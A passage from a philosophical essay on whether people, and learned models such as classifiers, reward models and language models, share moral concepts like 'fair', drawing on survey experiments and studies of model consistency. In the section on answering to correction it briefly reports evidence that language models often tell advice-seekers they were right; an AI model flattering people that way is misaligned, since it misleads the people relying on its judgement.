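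Participants gave the same answer to a reworded version of a question 86% of the time. Using a clustering method like the later one, the researchers estimated about five concepts per word, or about seven when the model was not biased toward fewer clusters. Adding sentences did not raise the estimate much. Here too, people usually overestimated how many others would agree with them.

An observer could work out someone's criteria from these verdicts, but not from comparisons between penguins and whales. The verdicts support the claim that speakers of one language apply "fair" and "just" in several stable ways without realising how much they differ. But they don't show how often people disagree in ordinary life, because the researchers chose borderline cases to bring out disagreement. The estimates for "fairness" and "day" were similar, but this doesn't establish that "fairness" varies no more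 than "day", because the researchers looked for divisive sentences for both words.

Participants can also give different verdicts because they assume different facts. One may have imagined that the unpaid workers would get their wages next month, and another that they never would. The two might apply the same criterion and still answer differently, as Ana and Ben did in the version where one of them thought a partner had been idling. An experiment would have to describe the cases in more detail to rule this out.

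Duan and Lupyan describe a survey study by Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad (2000) that avoids much of this problem by asking people how they had understood the question. The question was whether they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. About half had been thinking only of puffs they inhaled. About 23% counted only cigarettes they had finished, while 54% counted a cigarette after one puff. Two people with the same smoking history could therefore answer differently without either being mistaken about what they had done.

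A matching account explains this case well. Each person answered truly by their own criterion, and once they have the survey's definition of smoking a cigarette, they have nothing left to dispute. Ana and Ben would go on arguing about the coins even after being given a definition of "fair". People's criteria differ in about the same way in both cases, but the cases differ in what people do after they discover the difference, which none of these studies measured.

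### One speaker with two criteria

So far each speaker has had a single criterion for each word. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2017) questioned this for words like "water", in experiments based on Putnam's Twin Earth. They concluded that people use two sets of criteria for such words, one for deep structure and one for appearance and use, whereas Putnam relied on deep structure alone when he denied that XYZ is water. For a speaker with both sets, XYZ is water in one sense but not in another.

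If that is right, Putnam's verdict reflects only one of the ways people ordinarily classify liquids. An externalist can still say that the sense of "water" concerned with deep structure depends on chemistry, and that people share this sense without knowing any chemistry. But anyone who argues that moral words behave differently from "water" can no longer assume that everyone gives a single firm answer about water. Horgan and Timmons's comparison is less affected than some, because it depended on whether people would have anything left to argue about. The visitor to Twin Earth and her hosts could settle the matter by agreeing that the liquid is water in one sense but not in another.

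Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman found a related pattern for words such as "scientist" in *Dual Character Concepts and the Normative Dimension of Conceptual Representation* (2013). People can call someone a scientist because she runs experiments and analyses data, or because she is devoted to the search for truth, which those activities are meant to serve. If a woman does this work but cares nothing for the search for truth, it sounds natural to say that she is clearly a scientist in one sense, but that if you think about what it really means to be a scientist, she isn't one at all, though the same remark about a bus driver would be baffling.

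The second criterion is evaluative, so "scientist" is partly like "fair". Two people with the same two criteria might still argue about whether the woman is a scientist, because one gives more weight to her work and the other to her values. Gallie described disputes over "the champions" in much the same way, as cases where people rank the parts of a single achievement differently. A defender of matching could answer that the ranking is part of the criterion, since it affects the verdict. But then any two people who weighed the parts differently would again have different concepts.

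Real people may also differ less sharply than Ana and Ben do. Someone who favours equal shares might say that there is a sense in which a 60–40 split is fair, but that ultimately it isn't. She would have some grasp of the criterion she rejects, as Gallie required of people who contest a word. An experiment that allowed only the answers "fair" and "unfair" would record her as having Ana's criterion but would not record her grasp of the other one.

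### Whether both sides can be right

A shared concept was supposed to explain why Ana and Ben can't both be right. Researchers have asked ordinary people whether both sides of a moral dispute can be right. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) reviews several dozen studies. In one of the most influential, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008) told participants that someone else had rejected a moral statement the participants accepted. Participants could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was mistaken, or that they themselves might be mistaken.

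Goodwin and Darley concluded that people see a strong objective element in their core ethical beliefs, but participants' answers varied a good deal with the statement. Most treated the wrongness of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as objective, but most did not treat the permissibility of stem cell research that way. The researchers also counted "I might be mistaken" as a subjectivist answer, although someone who thinks there is a right answer can admit that they may be wrong about it.

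People's answers also depend on who is disagreeing. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes how Hagop Sarkissian, Jennifer Wright, Knobe and two colleagues varied how far participants had to consider other perspectives. Some of the characters in the disputes were aliens obsessed with pentagons. When both parties came from one culture, participants typically said that one of them must be wrong. Hopster's *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism* (2019) reports that participants were more inclined to say both could be correct when the parties had different cultural or evolutionary backgrounds.

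In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe used a similar method and found cases in which people say that two speakers disagree but deny that at least one of them must be wrong. This fits Plunkett and Sundell's account of disagreement and weakens arguments like Hare's, which infer a shared meaning from disagreement.

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to improve on the earlier surveys. They first explained the difference between making a moral judgement and making a claim about the nature of morality, and tested whether participants understood it. They then set five tasks about morality in general. In one, they asked participants whether moral facts are more like discoveries, divine commandments, cultural inventions, individual inventions or illusions. Two further tasks used up to ten particular sentences, including one about whether a world where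 wealth is equally distributed is more just than one where it is not.

In the disagreement task, two people from the same culture contradicted each other. Participants could say that one was right and the other wrong, that both were right, that both were wrong, or that neither was right or wrong. Those who gave the first answer then considered two people from different cultures, each of whom agreed with most of their own culture. The researchers classified participants who now said that both were right as cultural relativists. They used a last version of the story to identify people who think that morality depends on God's commands.

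Pölzler and Wright surveyed 172 people and analysed the answers of 117, excluding those who failed attention checks, rushed, or showed poor understanding. Leaving aside the tasks on whether moral sentences can be true or false at all, 77% of answers to the general tasks and 89% of answers about particular sentences rejected objective moral truth. Fifty-nine participants consistently gave anti-realist answers, and none consistently gave realist ones. For the sentence about equal wealth, 12% of answers were realist.

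Not all of the 89% of answers allowed Ana and Ben both to be right. Ana and Ben belong to one community, and cultural relativists think that when two people from the same culture disagree, one is right and the other wrong. About 40% of the answers about particular sentences took that view of people from the same culture. The most common of these answers, at 42%, was that both people are right because moral truth depends on what each individual believes.

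This last answer resembles what a matching account implies about Ana and Ben, which is that both are right because they are talking about different properties. But in the option participants were given, both people are right because each person's beliefs make moral sentences true. There was no option on which the two people meant different things by "just", so we can't tell from the study how many participants would have preferred that explanation. Pölzler and Wright report that the results stayed much the same when they later removed the added explanations, but without them the answer "both are right" fits either reason.

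There are also reasons to be cautious about the numbers. When participants chose among six theories, two of them realist, about 32% chose a realist theory, which is close to the one-third that random guessing would produce. As evidence against guessing, the researchers point out that many people gave consistent answers across tasks. They add that in a separate study using the disagreement task, people gave mostly realist answers about science and mostly anti-realist answers about social conventions and personal preferences. The sample was mostly white and entirely American, and the long instructions may have changed what people thought.

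Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra (2022), in *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, found that people do not predominantly believe in objective moral error, progress or knowledge, which belief in objective moral truth would lead them to accept. If many people deny that a moral opinion can be objectively mistaken, some may refuse for that reason to call their former opinions false, and not because they think their concept has changed. Ana might do the same with her old verdicts if Ben changed her mind.

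Hopster argues that surveys like these record people's first reactions, while philosophers usually want to know what people would accept on reflection. The purpose of a conversation also seems to affect people's answers. He describes experiments by Matthew Fisher, Knobe and colleagues in which people who argued to learn tended to say that a controversial moral question had more than one correct answer, while people who argued to win were more likely to say that it had only one. These people probably did not change their concepts when they changed their aims, so answers about whether both sides can be right are a poor guide to how many concepts people are using.

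### Testing the Moral Twin Earth judgement

No published experiment appears to have asked ordinary speakers whether moral words on the two planets mean the same, as Horgan and Timmons asked their readers. The nearest evidence, from Sarkissian and his colleagues and from Khoo and Knobe, suggests that people would say the visitor and her host disagree, but that many would not insist that one of them must be wrong. The first answer would help Horgan and Timmons, but the second would help them less, because Boyd's theory also implies that neither speaker has to be wrong.

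The pentagon-loving aliens differ from us in what they approve of, but participants may also have doubted whether an alien's approval plays the same part in its life as ours does in our lives. A better test would vary the two separately. Researchers could tell some participants that the islanders call equal divisions "tavo", and others that they call proportional divisions "tavo". Within each group, half would learn that the islanders object to any other division, and half that they only record which divisions are tavo, as people might record the weather. All participants would then say whether "tavo" means "fair", and whether Ana contradicts an islander if she calls a split fair and the islander says it isn't tavo.

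Answers that depended mainly on whether the islanders object would support the intuition behind the practical-role view, while answers that depended mainly on which divisions the islanders call "tavo" would favour matching. Telling some participants that "tavo" came from the English of shipwrecked sailors would show whether a common history also matters. Dowell would deny that even a clear result showed what English words mean, but it would at least replace philosophers' reports of what competent speakers would say with speakers' actual answers.

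## What a learned model would need to share a concept with people

Verdicts like the ones psychologists collect can also serve as training data. Suppose a company asks 100 labellers whether a 50–50 split between two partners is fair when one did 70 percent of the work and the other did 30 percent. Sixty say yes and forty say no. The company then fits a classifier, a program that takes the partners' contributions and a proposed split and estimates the probability *p* that a labeller would call the split fair.

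To fit the program, the company minimises log loss, a standard penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes. A label of "fair" costs −ln *p* and a label of "unfair" costs −ln(1 − *p*), so the hundred labels together cost

−60 ln *p* − 40 ln(1 − *p*)

The loss is lowest where 60/*p* = 40/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.6. The average loss per label is then 0.673, compared with 0.693 for an output of 0.5 and 0.984 for an output of 0.9. If the company wants a yes-or-no verdict, it can count every output above 0.5 as "fair". The classifier then gives Ana's verdict, although nobody has written her principle into it.

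How closely the model agrees with her depends on who labelled the cases. The table shows the outputs for three groups of labellers when the contributions were 70/30. Some labellers accept only equal splits and some only proportional ones. The third group also includes people who use the formula for dividing coins with *k* = 0.5, which gives a split of about 60/40 here.

| Labellers | 50–50 | 60–40 | 70–30 | Verdict with a cut-off of 0.5 |
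|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 equal, 40 proportional | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | only 50–50 is fair |
| 45 equal, 55 proportional | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | only 70–30 is fair |
| 40 equal, 25 in between, 35 proportional | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | every split is unfair |

In the last row the classifier rejects every split, although each labeller thought that one of them was fair.

### Verdicts and the process behind them

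With the first group of labellers, the classifier could work by adding 0.6 if a split is equal and 0.4 if it is proportional. A split that is only proportional scores 0.4, which is below the cut-off, so the classifier gives Ana's verdict in every case. If a criterion is just whatever assigns verdicts to cases, a matching account implies that the classifier has her concept of fairness. It also implies that the company could give the classifier a different concept by lowering the cut-off to 0.3, since it would then accept proportional splits too.

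Most defenders of matching would ask what produces the verdicts. For Peacocke, a speaker's tacit knowledge of a rule explains her verdicts. The classifier gives weight to equality only because equality predicts what labellers say. Dependence on training doesn't show this difference, since other labellers would have given the classifier different verdicts and a different upbringing would have given Ana a different rule. The difference is clearer when a new consideration comes up. If Ana learns that one partner worked while ill, she can ask herself whether that matters to fairness and decide that it doesn't. The classifier has no input for illness and no way to consider whether it needs one, so it is hard to say what its criterion would be after ideal reflection.

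A classifier can also agree with people for the wrong reason. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions one that learned to label pictures "wolf" if they had snow in the background. If every training case had 100 coins, the coin classifier might respond to the number 50 instead of to equality, and it would agree with Ana until someone asked about a 40–40 split of 80 coins.

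Developers train language models on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. These models have no fixed list of inputs, so anyone can tell one about the partner's illness, but its answer may still come from a process unlike a person's. The abstract of a talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, suggests that models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns point to features of human thought that may be essential to what we mean by "concept". One candidate is the ability to recombine concepts freely, so that anyone who can think that a wage is fair and that a split is equal can also think that the split is fair. The author's reply in the *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* is more cautious. It holds that one can argue for a deep difference between human thinking and current chatbots without claiming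 that having concepts requires free recombination. That seems right, because a difference in process prevents sharing a concept only if the process is part of what makes it that concept.

### Whether a model's words refer

Externalists put less weight on what happens inside a speaker. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses externalism to answer the argument that a language model receives only strings of symbols, whose form can't determine what they refer to.

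They ask us to imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks aren't about anybody. But if a logic student called Luke reads that sentence in a bad article and texts it to a friend, he has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the result. Luke knows nothing that would distinguish Peano from Gödel, but his word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model trained on the same article has received a string with the same history.

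Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim that this settles the matter. The remaining question is whether the model belongs to the community, which may require it to intend to use words as the community does. They think any such intention would have to be "lightweight", like that of a child who refers successfully but can't explain what reference is, and they leave open whether models can have one. They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can write about Peano. This shows that isolation from the world need not prevent reference, but nobody doubts that Izzy, as a human being, can have intentions.

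Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that meaning depends much more on intentions. In one example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says that a bat is stuck there. What she said seems false, even though everyone else can see the object and would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. So her intention helps determine what her word means. "Fair" is similarly ambiguous, since it can describe a division or name a market. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that borrowing a word from other people also takes an intention. They cite Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

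They allow that such intentions can be implicit, but argue that models lack even implicit ones. A model splits text into pieces that need not be meaningful units, and it represents "bat" by the same list of numbers, or vector, whichever meaning the writer intended. Its training rewards only the prediction of the next piece, and the same design works for images or proteins, so nothing in the training or design identifies the data as language.

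The argument about "bat" is weaker than it looks. A model starts with the same vector for both meanings, but later processing adjusts it based on the surrounding words, so "bat" near "cricket" can end up with a different vector from "bat" near "wings". Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that any set of vectors allows many interpretations, but the same is true of brain states. This point has more force against the coin classifier, which would run the same way if its numbers were about rainfall. The word "fair" appears only where the company attached it to the output.

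The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than Mandelkern and Linzen. In 2021 they argued that AI systems' words refer, but that standard externalist theories are too centred on humans to explain how. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their more recent "Whole Hog Thesis", according to which ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs and desires. If that is true, ChatGPT can have the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require.

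In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss one of Cappelen and Dever's reasons, which is that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA, an early chatbot, but persists with today's models. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a lasting impression isn't thereby correct, since better performance could simply strengthen an illusion. The second reply is better, because people also lose the thread of long conversations, and we don't conclude from this that they have no beliefs.

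Even a successful argument for reference would not establish that a model shares a concept with anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen argue only that a model's *words* refer, not that the model itself refers to anything by using them. Reference is also less settled for "fair" than for "Peano". A model trained on the writings of people like Ana and people like Ben inherits whatever "fair" refers to in their community, if it refers to any one thing there. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave the reference of its words indeterminate. They add that the same is true of people on a smaller scale.

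### Meaning from relations to other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that a system must connect its words to objects before they can mean anything. They hold that meaning arises from conceptual role, the relations between a thinker's internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates their view with the concepts of justice, a prime number and a quark. People don't learn these directly from perception, and text contains the relations between concepts that give the words their meaning. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning.

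Piantadosi and Hill therefore argue that we can't find out what a model means from its design, its training data or the quantity that its training minimised. We have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. If they are right, we can't object to a model on the ground that its developers trained it only to predict text, which was a large part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case. The use of log loss doesn't settle what the coin classifier means either. But the classifier does badly on Piantadosi and Hill's test, because nothing in it links "unfair" to "owe" or "deserve". A language model might have such links. If telling the model who did the work changed its verdict on a split, we could check whether this also changed its answer about who owes whom ten coins.

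Researchers have been divided about whether text alone is enough for a model to understand language. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of those working on language technology agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that even theories that base meaning on inference require some interaction with the world. People go from seeing a cat to saying "this is a cat", and from words to action. "Fair" depends less than "cat" on what people can see and more on what they do, because people object to what they judge unfair.

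A model also learns both sides' inferences. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, treat fairness as a "social object" and the concept of it as everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies fairness. They think of a language model as a small version of a society's whole stock of meanings, including its contradictions. They conclude that even a model whose developers have done nothing to make it behave well already grasps human values "in concept". But this definition makes the concept as broad as a conception. No individual has all of a society's associations with fairness, so the model's concept would not exactly match anyone's.

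A more modest claim is that the model can reproduce both the inferences Ana and Ben share and those on which they differ. An anthropologist who had studied them both could do that too. She could predict that Ana would accept the 50–50 split and Ben would refuse it, even if she had no view on whether it was fair.

### Answering to correction

On the connectedness account, people share a concept partly because they treat one another's uses of a word as about the same thing and adjust their own use accordingly. A model's training connects it causally to human uses of "fair", but that isn't enough, since a dictionary is causally connected to them too. AbuMusab, in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, argues that the capacity to converse is enough to make chatbots social agents. If so, a chatbot is at least a candidate for membership in the tradition of using the word. To be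 a member, it must also be able to respond to correction.

Suppose the company discovers that 30 of the 60 labellers who called the 50–50 split fair had misread the case and thought both partners did equal work. Without them, only 30 of the remaining 70 labellers call the split fair, so the refitted classifier outputs about 0.43 and its verdict changes. But the company made the correction, and the classifier would have fitted labels given as a joke just as well if the company had added them. Burge's patient, by contrast, changes his own mind when his doctor corrects him.

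A chatbot that learned of the misreading could likewise withdraw its verdict and warn that those 30 people's other labels might also be mistaken. The change might last only until the end of the conversation, unless its developers stored it or retrained the model. That is a serious limitation, but a person who forgot the correction overnight would still have understood it.

The chatbot must also be able to resist a bad correction. If Ana could get it to call a split fair by insisting, and Ben could then get it to call the same split unfair, it would just be agreeing with whoever spoke last. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, cites evidence that language models often tell people who ask for advice that they were right. A model that always did this would be a poor participant in a dispute about fairness, however much it had read on the subject.

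### A classifier, a reward model and an agent

When the coin classifier outputs 0.4 for a 70–30 split, nothing else in the classifier changes. If someone objects and divides the coins again, that person gives the output its practical role.

The company could also use the classifier as a reward model, a program whose scores serve to train another program. Developers often fit reward models to people's rankings of a system's answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose a second program proposes a 50–50 split with probability *q* after contributions of 70/30, and a 70–30 split otherwise. If the first group of labellers supplied the data, its average reward is

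0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

This is highest when *q* = 1, so training pushes the program to propose equal splits every time, although 40 of the 100 labellers thought them unfair. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original program. If that program proposed each split half the time, and the penalty is 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the change, the best value of *q* is about 0.88.

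The score now guides the other program's behaviour rather than the reward model's own. Hare distinguishes what speakers do *in* using a word from what they achieve *by* using it. The score has the effect of a commendation, since it makes equal splits more likely, but that doesn't show that the reward model commends anything.

An agent, a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, can give "unfair" a role closer to the one it has for Ana and Ben. Suppose an agent drafts a 60–40 proposal, judges it unfair and revises it before sending it. We would need to know whether the judgement caused the revision, because a filter that blocked unequal numbers would have had the same result. To check, we could tell the agent that both partners had agreed to 60–40 in advance. If it then judged the split fair and sent the proposal, its judgement would seem to be guiding its actions. If it judged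 the split fair but still held the proposal back, something else would be responsible. We could also see how it responds when Ben calls one of its proposals unfair, since part of the word's role is that people expect an answer to their objections.

Other people's responses can supply a word's practical role for someone who already thinks with the word, but they can't replace that thinking. Dora, who is unmoved by unfairness, seems to share Ana's concept because she learned the word in a community where it has the usual role. She also reasons with it, well enough to persuade Ana that she has misjudged a case. The classifier's users belong to that community too, but this isn't enough to give the classifier the concept. If it were, the same would be true of a pair of scales that lit a red lamp whenever two piles of coins had different weights. Ana might treat the lamp as a complaint without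 thinking that the scales had a concept of fairness.

Even the agent's role may depend on other people. Freire and colleagues call a system an "agentic tool" if it pursues goals with some autonomy, within objectives and limits that people set. They don't assume that it has human-like intentions or motives. An agent that revises unfair proposals because its developers trained it to could fit this description. Its judgement would still guide its actions, much as a child's sense of fairness guides what she does, even if she learned it entirely from her parents.

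The agent may not need feelings either, since Dora seems to share the concept without resenting unfair splits. Lu thinks theories in which moral judgements express emotions or desires are badly suited to AI systems, which may have neither. But Lu also holds that an AI could have an intention without feeling anything, following the philosopher Michael Bratman in treating an intention as a plan-like state that organises later action. Gibbard's expressivism is based on plans, so it might apply to an agent that emotivism excludes.

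### Concepts before values

Rane and colleagues argue that people can't align an AI system's values with their own until the system understands the world through the same concepts. In one example, a young child thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult may find it hard to agree on a fair way to share the juice. Both might want equal shares, so arguing about the value of equality wouldn't address the cause of their disagreement.

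They want people to be able to communicate with AI systems in ordinary language as well as they do with one another. They propose adding sight, sound and other senses to what models learn from text, using studies of human understanding to set a standard for what models should grasp, and having people and models resolve misunderstandings by interacting. They note that reinforcement learning from human feedback acts on behaviour, and that nobody knows exactly how it affects a model's concepts. In the coin example, for instance, a program could learn to propose equal splits without grasping why people care about them.

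The proposal is convincing for "juice" and "wolf", where a mistaken classification can undermine a value everyone shares. With "fair", concepts and values are harder to separate. If sharing the concept requires the same criteria, the company has to choose between Ana's criteria and Ben's before it can align the model's concept, and that is already a choice between values. If Ana and Ben share the concept despite their different criteria, a model could share it too, but the company would still have to decide which splits the model should propose. Cameras and microphones wouldn't help much with either problem, because Ana and Ben already agree about everything they can see.

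### When an AI system would have ethics of its own

Lu proposes three conditions for an AI system to have ethics of its own, as opposed to principles its designers impose. The system must be capable of moral reasoning, which includes working out for itself which principles to follow. It must have moral intentionality, meaning it intends to do what those principles require. And it must be capable of moral reflection, so that it can revise its principles when it finds they conflict. Lu defines all three by what a system can do, and does not require consciousness or feeling.

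An agent that divides coins would meet the conditions if it derived a rule from cases it had thought through, acted on the rule, and changed the rule after noticing, for example, that it had no good reason to favour equal shares of coins but not of fish. Changing the rule because of a low score from a reward model would not count.

Lu claims that current language models meet none of the conditions, because they predict likely text and avoid harmful requests only under constraints that people have imposed. These reasons mainly describe how developers train the models. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, such a description can't show what a model's internal states do. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Ellie Pavlick's similar view that researchers should settle questions about meaning by studying those states. Freire and colleagues describe systems that do more than predict text, since they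 pursue goals with some autonomy. This doesn't refute Lu, though, because people still set the goals, and pursuing a goal is not the same as choosing a moral principle.

Lu's own analogy weakens the argument from training. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers credited its success to massive search and human-written rules. After AlphaGo beat the best Go players, professionals began to study its moves, and Lu thinks it is hard to deny that it had insight into the game. Yet AlphaGo's designers also chose what its training rewarded, which was winning. If AlphaGo's insight is still its own, training with rewards can't by itself prevent a model from having its own moral principles.

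Having ethics of one's own is also different from sharing a moral concept. Dora has no intention of acting fairly, so she fails the second condition, but she seems to share the concept of fairness with Ana. A system could also meet all three conditions without sharing Ana's concept. AlphaGo's successors learned by playing against themselves, without the human games that AlphaGo first learned from. Suppose a group of programs developed a word in that way, with no human text in their training, and used it to reject some divisions of computing time and demand others. On the connectedness account, these programs could not share the concept of fairness with people, and neither could the islanders who say "tavo". Hare would translate the programs' word as "fair" if it had the same role in what they did.

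## What tests of learned models have found

Most experiments on language models' concepts test whether models match people, either in how they relate words to one another or in which cases they apply a word to. In other experiments, researchers look inside a model for a state that corresponds to a moral concept, and change it. The researchers were not trying to decide between philosophical accounts of shared concepts, so a result that counts against sharing on one account may be irrelevant on another.

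### Comparing similarity spaces

A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, which researchers cannot compare directly with anything in a person's head. They can still test whether the words people judge similar are also similar in the model. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) did this with 40 German nouns in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*. They showed 40 native speakers sets of three nouns, such as the words for body, face and figure, and asked which was the odd one out. Each participant judged 247 of the 9,880 possible sets, so the group covered every set once.

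Any two nouns occur together in 38 sets, each time with a different third noun. The researchers measured the similarity of two nouns as the share of those sets in which the participant picked the third noun as the odd one. If that happened in 19 of the 38 sets containing "body" and "face", their similarity would be 0.5. For a model, they used the angle between the two words' lists of numbers. They then computed the rank correlation between the human and model similarities across all 780 pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs had the same order of similarity for people and for the model.

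The correlations ran from 0.53 for word2vec, an early system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, down to 0.14 for GPT-2. Part of the agreement came from concreteness, or how closely a word relates to sensory experience, which is higher for "table" than for "justice". Iaia and colleagues estimated the part of each word's list of numbers that its concreteness could predict, subtracted it, and compared the spaces again. The correlations fell by 20.6% on average, and by 26% for word2vec, which would take it from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing the effects of word frequency, length or spelling changed the correlations by less than 7.6%.

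So people and models agree partly because both separate things one can touch from things one can't. A model could do that without grasping how justice differs from mercy. But most of the correlation remained after accounting for concreteness, and the researchers had picked their nouns from a group that varied unusually widely in concreteness, which gave it more chance to affect the result. They also tested GPT-2 and the other large models using only the numbers each model starts with, before it takes any context into account. GPT-2's low score is therefore weak evidence about its later processing, and weaker evidence about current models.

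Even a correlation of 1 would not show that two people apply a word by the same criteria. Ana and Ben might answer every odd-one-out question the same way, because both find "fair" closer to "just" than to "table", and still disagree about the coins. A low correlation is also compatible with a shared concept, since people who compare penguins differently still point to the same birds. The method compares conceptions, so it would count as evidence about concepts only on a view like Piantadosi and Hill's, where a word's relations to other words make up much of its meaning.

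### Correct definitions and wrong applications

A better test of criteria is whether a model applies a word to the right cases. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, started from the observation that people misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. So a teacher can tell whether a student understands a concept by asking a few well-chosen questions.

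"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. One interpretation is correct. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a person could answer correctly only by having the correct interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages in the story of Potemkin, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but has a different interpretation.

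The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how well they then used the concepts they had defined correctly. For the first task, the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

| Task | Reported score | Share of answers that were wrong |
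|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example is an instance of the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an instance that meets certain constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance | 0.40 | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers. They support this with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not measure how often people make mistakes on the same tasks. This matters most for the psychological biases, where the models had to agree with behavioural scientists about posts from an online forum. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might also disagree with the experts about whether a post contains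 it.

The concept "haiku" could plausibly depend on a definition, but a definition would be a poor basis for "fair". Ana and Ben would both define a fair division as one that gives people what they are due, and neither would conclude from the other's verdicts that the definition was a sham. The experiment is therefore most informative about concepts with an agreed rule.

For those concepts, defenders of matching would judge the models by their verdicts rather than their definitions, and conclude that the models often lacked the usual criterion. Yet calling a model's answer wrong assumes that its word "haiku" is about haikus. If the model had another concept, its answer could be correct by its own criterion, as Ben's verdicts are. An externalist can accept both the errors and the shared concept, just as Burge's patient had the concept of arthritis even when he misapplied it to his thigh.

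The patient also accepted correction from his doctor. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) bears on whether models do something similar. In one experiment, models classified texts using labels whose definitions the researchers had swapped. The models scored significantly higher when labels and definitions matched, and the paper concludes that they generally follow a definition in the prompt over the associations they learned in training. That makes them easy to correct, but the patient deferred to doctors in particular. A model that adopts any definition it receives is following an instruction, like a person who agrees to call cats "dogs" during a game.

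### Whether a model has one criterion

A model that misapplies a word might consistently follow a slightly unusual criterion, or it might have no single criterion. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. The two responses conflicted in about 11% of cases. On the researchers' scale, where 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before answering, scored 0.03 and 0.04.

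In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. Claude 3.5 correctly concluded that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not endorse its own answer.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, repeated this kind of test on 491 concepts with ten models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On their scale, 0 means a model's judgement agrees with its earlier output no more often than chance, and 1 means it always agrees. The average was 0.89 when the model had to produce a valid example, 0.67 for an invalid one, and 0.60 when it had to list several true examples. The first two average 0.78, the same as the earlier study's overall result when put on this scale. The concepts and prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no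 sign that models had become much more consistent.

Consistency does not make a model agree with people, either. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models' consistency scores with their performance on a set of medical cases in which doctors had confirmed that models make mistakes. The models that applied concepts more consistently repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for differences in benchmark performance. Ten models and one medical dataset are too few to establish a general rule, but the result makes sense because someone can apply a mistaken criterion with perfect consistency. Ben, for example, never contradicts himself about the coins, yet he disagrees with Ana in three cases out of four.

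Models' moral judgements are similarly uneven. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes an experiment from his laboratory that used 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement in order of importance. A ladder might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. When models compared the versions directly, they put them in the expected order about 97% of the time. The models then had to choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. A model with coherent values should choose the more important versions more often. The best models had coherence scores between 70% and 80%, while a model trained only to predict text scored 10%.

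These results make it harder to explain a speaker's verdicts by a single tacit rule, as Peacocke did. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models don't fit the usual expectation that verdicts have a single source. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every morning, leaving only notes for the next group. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury has to return one verdict. Similarly, many mechanisms in a model work in parallel, and the others can override the sound ones.

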